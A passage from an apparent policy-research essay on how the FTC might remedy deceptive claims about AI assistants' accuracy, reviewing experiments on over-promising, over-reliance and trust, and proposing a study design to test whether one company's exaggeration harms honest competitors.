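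A product can also get worse while its reputation stays the same, as happened in one of the older cases that Wright relied on. For 60 years the Royal Baking Powder Company advertised its powder as superior because it contained cream of tartar and not phosphate. When cream of tartar became expensive, the company switched to phosphate. It corrected the list of ingredients and dropped the old claim, but kept labels that looked the same. The FTC required it to tell the public about the change, although nothing in the new advertisements was false by itself. The FTC could make the same argument against a company that spends years promoting its assistant's accuracy and then quietly moves subscribers to a cheaper, less accurate model under the same name.

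An order that names a product can also fail to cover its replacement. If the FTC bars false claims about "LeaseHelper 3", the company can repeat them about "HomeHelper 1". The DoNotPay order avoids this by covering any online product the company controls that supposedly provides a professional service. It also binds the company's successors, but it would probably not cover a founder who left and started an unrelated company. In Wright's other example, the Waltham Watch Company had stopped making clocks and passed its name to a successor, which sold imported clocks as the work of a "famous 150-year-old company". The successor had to disclose that the old Waltham company had not made them.

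Orders can be too broad as well. The order against Intuit covered "any goods or services", including products that had nothing to do with taxes, and Jones called it "remarkably broad". For an AI company, the FTC would do better to define an order by the type of claim and the type of task, such as any claim about how accurately a product reads legal documents. The order would then still apply if the company renamed the product or changed its model, but it wouldn't cover unrelated products such as a photo editor.

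### What a corrective notice for an assistant should say

Warner-Lambert could correct its claim in one flat sentence because Listerine never prevented colds. An assistant that misreads one lease in seven is harder to describe. "It cannot check leases" would be false, and "it can make mistakes" would tell users nothing new. The notice has to replace the false belief with a more accurate one. Lewandowsky and colleagues found in their review that corrections work better when they give people an alternative account, not just a denial. For an assistant, that would usually be a measured failure rate for the advertised task. A notice to customers might read:

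> From March to September 2026 we advertised that our assistant checks home leases as well as a lawyer. We had not tested this. We have since tested the version you used on 400 leases, and it gave the wrong notice period for 60 of them. If you relied on it for a lease that is still running, check the notice period in the lease itself. The current version, released in November, was wrong for 12 of the same 400 leases.

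A customer can learn from this notice whether the problem affects her and what to do about it. Because the notice gives the dates and the version, it will stay accurate after the next update. The company would also have to confirm that it had not trained the new version on the 400 test leases, because if it had, the improvement might not carry over to other leases.

A company settling a case would resist the second sentence, because consent orders usually contain no admission. In the Doan's case, Novartis had to state that there was no evidence for its claim. The notice could likewise state that "no test showed" the assistant to be as good as a lawyer, which would describe the evidence without conceding that the company had broken the law.

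Software makers can target such a notice more precisely than Warner-Lambert, which had to reach everyone who watched television, including people who had never bought Listerine. The maker of an assistant can often identify the users who uploaded a lease and show the notice only to them, and again when they next upload one. It would have to check that this is consistent with its privacy promises, and it would still need to email former subscribers. People who saw the advertisement but never subscribed may also believe it, so if the claim was prominent enough to meet the Listerine test, the company would need to run a shorter notice in its public advertising.

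Before ordering a company to use particular wording, the regulator could test it with the kind of controlled survey that suits an advertising disclosure. The control group would read only that the company had settled a case.

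## Testing whether over-promising erodes trust

A regulator can act against a deceptive claim without showing that anyone's trust fell. But the economic argument for punishing such claims is that false advertising makes buyers doubt honest sellers too, and researchers can test that prediction. "Loss of trust" can mean several different outcomes, and an exaggerated advertisement could cause one without the others.

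### Distrust and misplaced reliance

People who feel misled by a company may stop believing that company, and they may also stop believing AI advertising from anyone. Researchers measure distrust of the company by asking about attitudes toward the brand, feelings of betrayal and willingness to buy again, and companies can see it in returns and cancellations. To measure distrust of AI advertising in general, an experimenter has to show misled people an advertisement from an unrelated company and compare their reactions with those of people who weren't misled.

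Reliance is what a person does with the product's answers. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of research on decisions made with AI, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. An experimenter therefore needs to measure how often people accept each kind. Someone who accepts 90 percent of the correct advice and 85 percent of the incorrect advice is over-relying, even if she describes herself as skeptical. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) also recommends recording whether people click on sources, since someone who relies heavily on an assistant and rarely checks it may have avoided mistakes so far only by luck.

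Questionnaires can be a poor guide to reliance, because people may report some distrust of an AI model and still adopt its answers. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had 128 psychology students discuss five science and logic questions with a language model that argued for an assigned answer. In the first four conversations, the model was always wrong for some students and always right for others. Nobody told the students which answers were correct. Afterward, students in the always-wrong group rated the model as mistaken more often (4.0 on a seven-point scale, against 3.0). But when it disagreed with them on the fifth question, they adopted its answer 89 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent in the always-right group.

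### Does distrust spread to other advertisers?

The main evidence that over-promising erodes trust is older than today's AI assistants. In *The Defensive Consumer*, Darke and Ritchie (2007) reported a series of studies on how people respond to advertising after an advertisement has deceived them. Deceived participants became more negative about later advertisements from the same company, and also about advertisements that came from other companies and regions, promoted different products, or made different types of claim. Even advertisers with superior products suffered. Darke and Ritchie attribute this to defensive stereotyping, in which the deception brings to mind a negative belief about advertising and marketing in general, and people then apply that belief to the next advertisement they see.

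This is close to the evidence required for the lemons argument, because it shows one seller's lie harming an honest seller. However, the effect depends on people realizing that an advertisement deceived them, and users of an AI assistant often don't. A negative reaction to the next advertisement in a study also may not last until someone chooses their next phone.

A disappointing product can have a similar effect. *Great expectations and broken promises* (Darke, Ashworth and Main, 2010) found that products that fall short of expectations create distrust, which carries over to unrelated products and companies. Buyers also get expectations from news reports, friends and films, so a poor product may spread distrust even if the company advertised it modestly.

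Nobody appears to have repeated Darke and Ritchie's studies with AI assistants. Two experiments from 2025 tested related questions and found less distrust than the earlier work would suggest.

In the first study, 401 Americans read about a fictional health insurer that said either that it used AI or that it didn't. In every version, the insurer later paid less than the customer expected, and the reader learned whether AI had calculated the payment. *AI-washing* (Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla, 2025) found that falsely claiming to use AI did no measurable damage. Attitudes toward the insurer averaged 2.44 on a seven-point scale, against 2.49 when the claim was true. Falsely denying the use of AI did considerable damage, with attitudes averaging 2.12, against 3.39 when the denial was true (d = 0.97).

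Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla suggest that people now expect companies to boast about AI. But the boast in their scenario promised nothing of value, because a patient who has just received too little money has no reason to wish that AI had done the calculation. If the insurer had advertised that its AI would get every valid claim paid in full, she would have lost something she was promised. The experiment shows that people don't punish every false statement about AI, but it doesn't show how they react to a false statement about what a product can do.

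The second experiment used a nationally representative sample of 3,861 people. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) found that people thought a news article was less accurate if it carried an AI label. The label did not make them more worried about online misinformation in general, so their doubts were limited to the article. But the label was an open disclosure, and learning that a company has lied could well have a broader effect.

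### Does the label "AI" put buyers off?

If exaggerated claims had already eroded trust, the word "AI" might make products harder to sell, and some experiments have found that it does. According to Washington State University's *Using the term ‘artificial intelligence’ in product descriptions reduces purchase intentions*, Mesut Cicek and colleagues surveyed more than 1,000 American adults in 2024 and consistently found that products were less popular when the description mentioned artificial intelligence. Fortune (2024) describes one comparison, with about 200 participants, between products labeled "AI-powered" and "high tech". The "high tech" label is a sensible control because it also suggests a modern product.

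The result does not show why people dislike the label. Past disappointment is one possible reason, but people may also worry about privacy or jobs, or prefer a vacuum cleaner with fewer things that can go wrong. None of the participants had used the products, so no advertisement for those products had misled them.

The effect also depends on the job the AI does. In *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026), 396 people considered a company that used either an AI or a person to oversee its moral compliance. They were more willing to buy from the company with the AI. For products with little moral risk, average purchase intention was 5.14 with the AI and 4.64 with the person. For riskier products, it was 4.86 and 4.48. People may think that an AI has no personal loyalties to bias it. In the insurance experiment, by contrast, participants liked the truthful company much less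 if it used AI (2.49 against 3.39). A general distrust of AI advertising should have lowered interest in both settings, so these label studies are weak evidence that such distrust exists.

### Changing the description and keeping the product

An experimenter can separate the effect of advertising from that of a poor product by giving everyone the same product and changing only what they hear about it beforehand.

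Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019), in *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, tested whether preparing people for an AI's errors made them more willing to accept it. Their software looked for meeting requests in emails and was right only half the time, though people in a pretest had expected about 75 percent. Some participants went straight to work on 20 emails, while others first saw an accuracy gauge, examples of the software's decisions, or a slider for adjusting how readily it flagged a request. When the software's errors were mostly missed requests, people who had received this preparation were more willing to accept it after use (5.23 against 4.56 on a seven-point scale). A version that mostly erred by flagging emails that weren't requests disappointed people less, and the preparation made no reliable difference.

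The positive result comes from 81 of the 325 people whose answers counted, and only 23 of those 81 had no preparation. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from just above zero to about 1.3 points, so honest preparation may help a lot or hardly at all. The comparison between the two versions has stronger evidence. Both were right half the time, but people judged the one with more false alarms to be about 13 percentage points more accurate, probably because ignoring a wrong suggestion takes less work than scheduling a missed meeting by hand. A buyer's disappointment therefore depends partly on which mistakes the product makes, as well as on the gap between advertised and actual accuracy.

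In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues, 2020), 140 people planned a trip with what they thought was a chatbot but was actually one of five trained freelancers. The freelancers did not know how the researchers had described the bot to each person. Some people had read that it was modeled on a "toddler" or an "inexperienced teenager", and others that it was modeled on a "trained professional travel assistant" or a "shrewd travel executive". After the conversation, people who had expected little were more willing to keep using the bot than those who had expected more (4.25 against 3.42 on a five-point scale).

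A follow-up study with 120 new people suggests that this result may not show that over-promising backfires. Those who saw no description thought the bot was about as competent as a "recent graduate". Willingness to keep using it averaged 3.35 among people who had expected a trained professional and 3.45 among those who had expected a recent graduate, a difference well within chance for groups of about 20. Only people who had expected a "toddler" were clearly more willing, at 4.42. The experiments therefore show that a company gains from promising absurdly little, but they are too small to show whether it loses by promising somewhat too much.

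Companies also have a good reason not to promise too little: a modest description may please the people who use an assistant, but fewer people are likely to try it. When Khadpe and colleagues asked 80 other people how likely they were to try each bot, the bots described as competent scored 2.95 on average and those described as incompetent scored 1.5.

The closest test with real language models had a different result. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026), 162 Americans used one of six GPT or Claude models to recreate a picture, write a message to an employer and invent funny acronyms. A web page first described the model either accurately or as a better or worse one from the same family, so some people using GPT-3.5 believed they had GPT-5. Before using the model, people rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 if the page oversold it, 5.33 if the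 page was accurate and 4.79 if the page undersold it. Using the model narrowed the gap between the oversold and undersold groups but did not close it.

People in the oversold group had worse models on average, because a page could not oversell the best model in the study. The description still had a lasting effect, as they left with a better impression than the undersold group. However, overselling had raised the first impression by only 0.13 points over an accurate description, which could easily have been due to chance. As in the chatbot experiments, most of the difference between the oversold and undersold groups came from underselling.

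Morabito and colleagues also found that people's opinions changed with whether they felt the model had met their expectations, not with the measured quality of their work. This partly supports the idea that disappointment drives distrust, but people reported both their opinions and whether their expectations were met in the same session, and someone in a good mood may rate both generously. *Trapped by Expectations* (2025), a study of chat-based search, found only a weak correlation (0.17) between satisfaction and the share of requests that exceeded a user's expectations.

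A false claim may also cause no disappointment. von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026), in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, gave 28 people, mostly students, an ordinary computer mouse and falsely told them in two of three rounds that AI was assisting it. Expected performance rose from 3.61 to about 5.6 on a seven-point scale, but speed, errors and workload ratings did not change reliably. Several people still described the fake AI support as smoother or faster, and no one suspected a deception, even when an interviewer raised the possibility. The sample was too small to rule out modest effects, and one fake version scored ten points lower for usability, though not reliably. Because the mouse worked, the participants had no failure to blame on the false claim. A buyer in the same position could pay extra for AI support that does not exist and still trust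 the brand.

### The Humane AI Pin, the Rabbit R1 and AI phones

Outside the laboratory, two gadgets from 2024 became the standard examples of AI products that promised too much. One was Humane's AI Pin, a small screenless device that clipped to clothing and was supposed to do many of a phone's jobs. It cost $699 plus $24 a month. In the launch video, the Pin gave a wrong answer about where to see a solar eclipse, and reviewers found the device slow, hot and often mistaken. The Verge reported that between May and August 2024 customers returned more Pins than they bought. Humane had shipped about 10,000, after hoping for 100,000 in the first year. In February 2025 HP agreed to buy much of the company's technology for $116 million, and Humane shut down the servers that the Pins needed.

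The Rabbit R1, a $199 handheld device, was supposed to use a "large action model" to operate apps for its owner. When it reached buyers in spring 2024, it worked with only four outside services, and reviewers complained that it often failed even with those. Rabbit stayed in business and added features through updates.

Both cases fit the theory that over-promising destroys trust in a brand. But buyers would probably have returned a slow, hot $699 device even if Humane had advertised it modestly, and no modestly advertised version was sold for comparison. The returns also can't show that distrust spread to other products. The Pin's failure clearly did not make wearable AI unsellable, since EssilorLuxottica said in early 2025 that it had sold two million pairs of Ray-Ban Meta glasses, which also contain an AI assistant, although many people may have bought them for the camera or the speakers.

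Surveys of phone owners show little enthusiasm for AI features. In a 2025 survey for CNET, 11 percent of American smartphone owners said AI features would make them upgrade, down from 18 percent a year earlier. SellCell, a site for selling used phones, surveyed people with AI-capable phones in late 2024 and reported that 73 percent of the iPhone users and 87 percent of the Samsung users thought the features added little or no value.

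Apple's delay of the new Siri may explain part of the drop in CNET's figures. But people would give the same answers if the features worked as advertised and they didn't need them. They may also have found that a free chatbot app does the same things on an old phone. Linking the drop to the advertising would have required survey questions about what people had expected and whether they still believed new announcements.

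### Growth in use despite the exaggeration

More than a billion people now use AI after several years of well-publicized exaggeration, which suggests that the market has not collapsed. Free versions probably help, because people can try an assistant on their own work without trusting the advertising.

Growth is still weak evidence that exaggeration does no harm. Use might have grown faster, or people might have paid more, without the exaggeration. A person can also use an assistant every day and dismiss everything its maker says about the next version. Free trials help less with devices, which people have to buy first, and with errors that users can't recognize.

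Products have also often caught up with their advertising. Siri gained its promised functions in 2026, and Samsung's newer refrigerators recognize far more than 37 foods. People who buy late may never experience the gap. But an early buyer whose assistant invented court cases in 2024 may refuse to use its much better successor, in which case her once reasonable distrust has become under-reliance. Better advertising can't easily persuade her, because she has learned to ignore it.

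### When people believe the advertisement

A buyer who never notices an advertisement's exaggeration may lose more than one who does. Suppose checking an answer takes 2 minutes and an undetected error wastes 60. Checking is then worthwhile if more than one answer in 30 is wrong (2/60). A buyer who believes an advertisement for "98 percent accuracy" expects one error in 50, so she sensibly stops checking. If the true accuracy is 90 percent, she loses 600 minutes to errors over 100 answers, which is 400 more than she would have spent checking them all. Another buyer distrusts all AI advertising and checks every answer from an assistant that is right 99 percent of the time. Over 100 answers, he spends 200 minutes to avoid one error that would have wasted 60, so he loses 140 minutes by checking.

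The numbers would differ for other tasks, and people don't catch every error when they check. But over-reliance will often do more harm than unnecessary checking, because the effort of checking is limited and the harm from an error may not be. The same is true of driving, where earlier surveys found that many owners were comfortable treating a partly automated car as self-driving.

People correct their over-reliance on an assistant only if they find out about its errors. In another experiment, Jones and colleagues randomly assigned 420 students to an assistant that was right four times or one that was wrong four times, and told only some students the correct answers as they went. The assistant then argued against a correct answer that the student had given confidently. Among students who talked with the assistant and had received feedback, 67 percent of those with the accurate assistant gave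 in, compared with 21 percent of those with the inaccurate one. Without feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 percent, a difference that could be chance.

The 67 percent is also a warning, because these students had good reason to trust the assistant and it led them to drop a correct answer. An honest advertisement with a high accuracy figure could also lead people to accept the few answers that are wrong. Fluent argument adds to the problem. Across the whole experiment, students adopted the wrong answer 42 percent of the time after a conversation, but only 17 percent of the time when they were simply told the answer. Blanchard and colleagues describe research in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while source citations and visible inconsistencies were associated with less over-reliance.

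The students saw no advertising, and the researchers had told the model to be persuasive, which a commercial assistant normally isn't when it makes a mistake. The experiment shows that trust starts high and that errors alone don't lower it, but not that advertising caused that trust. The acronym task in the experiment by Morabito and colleagues gives a hint that it could. People shown a description that oversold their model submitted text about twice as close to the model's wording as people shown one that undersold it (0.32 against 0.17 on a scale where 1 is identical). The oversold group had weaker models on average, which may explain some of the difference. The description did not measurably affect the quality of the finished work on these tasks.

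### How much of the market argument has support

FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson told the Senate that deceptive AI companies undermine innovation. His argument holds only if exaggeration raises buyers' expectations, buyers then discover the truth, their distrust spreads to honest companies, and those companies lose sales as a result.

There is good evidence that over-promising raises expectations, even for a product as familiar as a computer mouse. Darke and Ritchie's studies support the idea that when people know an advertisement deceived them, their distrust spreads beyond it, though this has not yet been shown for AI assistants. The argument is weaker on whether people discover the deception, because they often don't notice an assistant's errors. No experiment or sales figure shows that honest makers of AI products have lost business because buyers distrust the whole industry.

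Honest companies can lose business in a simpler way, if buyers believe the exaggeration. A company that truthfully advertises 90 percent accuracy will struggle against one that falsely advertises 98 percent, and the more people trust advertising, the more customers the honest company loses. The higher interest in trying the "trained professional" chatbot suggests this happens. Regulators could therefore defend their cases by pointing to diverted sales, a harm that Lanham Act plaintiffs already have to prove, without showing that trust has fallen.

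One experiment could test most of the remaining questions. Researchers would give people an assistant that answers questions about invented home leases, and would fix its accuracy at 70 percent by altering some of its answers. Half the participants would see an advertisement with a false claim of 95 percent accuracy, and the other half would see one with the true figure. In each group, only some participants would learn after every task whether the answer was right. The researchers would record how often participants accepted right answers, how often they accepted wrong ones, and whether they would use the assistant again.

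Two weeks later, everyone would receive $20 and see a truthful advertisement for an unrelated company's assistant. Each person would state the most they would pay for a month's use. The researchers would then draw a price at random and sell at that price to anyone who had named at least that much, so people would have no reason to misstate what the assistant was worth to them. The researchers would use the answers to estimate, in dollars, how much one company's exaggeration reduces what people will pay for another company's assistant.

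The important comparison is whether the false advertisement lowers these offers more among people who learned of the errors than among people who didn't. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, the researchers would need this many people in each of the four groups:

n = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.2² = 784

That is about 3,100 people, fewer than took part in the study of AI labels on news. A fifth group would see the 95 percent claim and use an assistant that is right 95 percent of the time, so the researchers could compare a broken promise with a kept one.

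If the market argument is right, then among people who learned of the same errors, those who saw the false claim should offer the second company less than those who saw the honest one. If over-reliance is the greater harm, then among people who received no feedback, those who saw the false claim should accept more wrong answers than those who saw the honest one, but offer the second company just as much.
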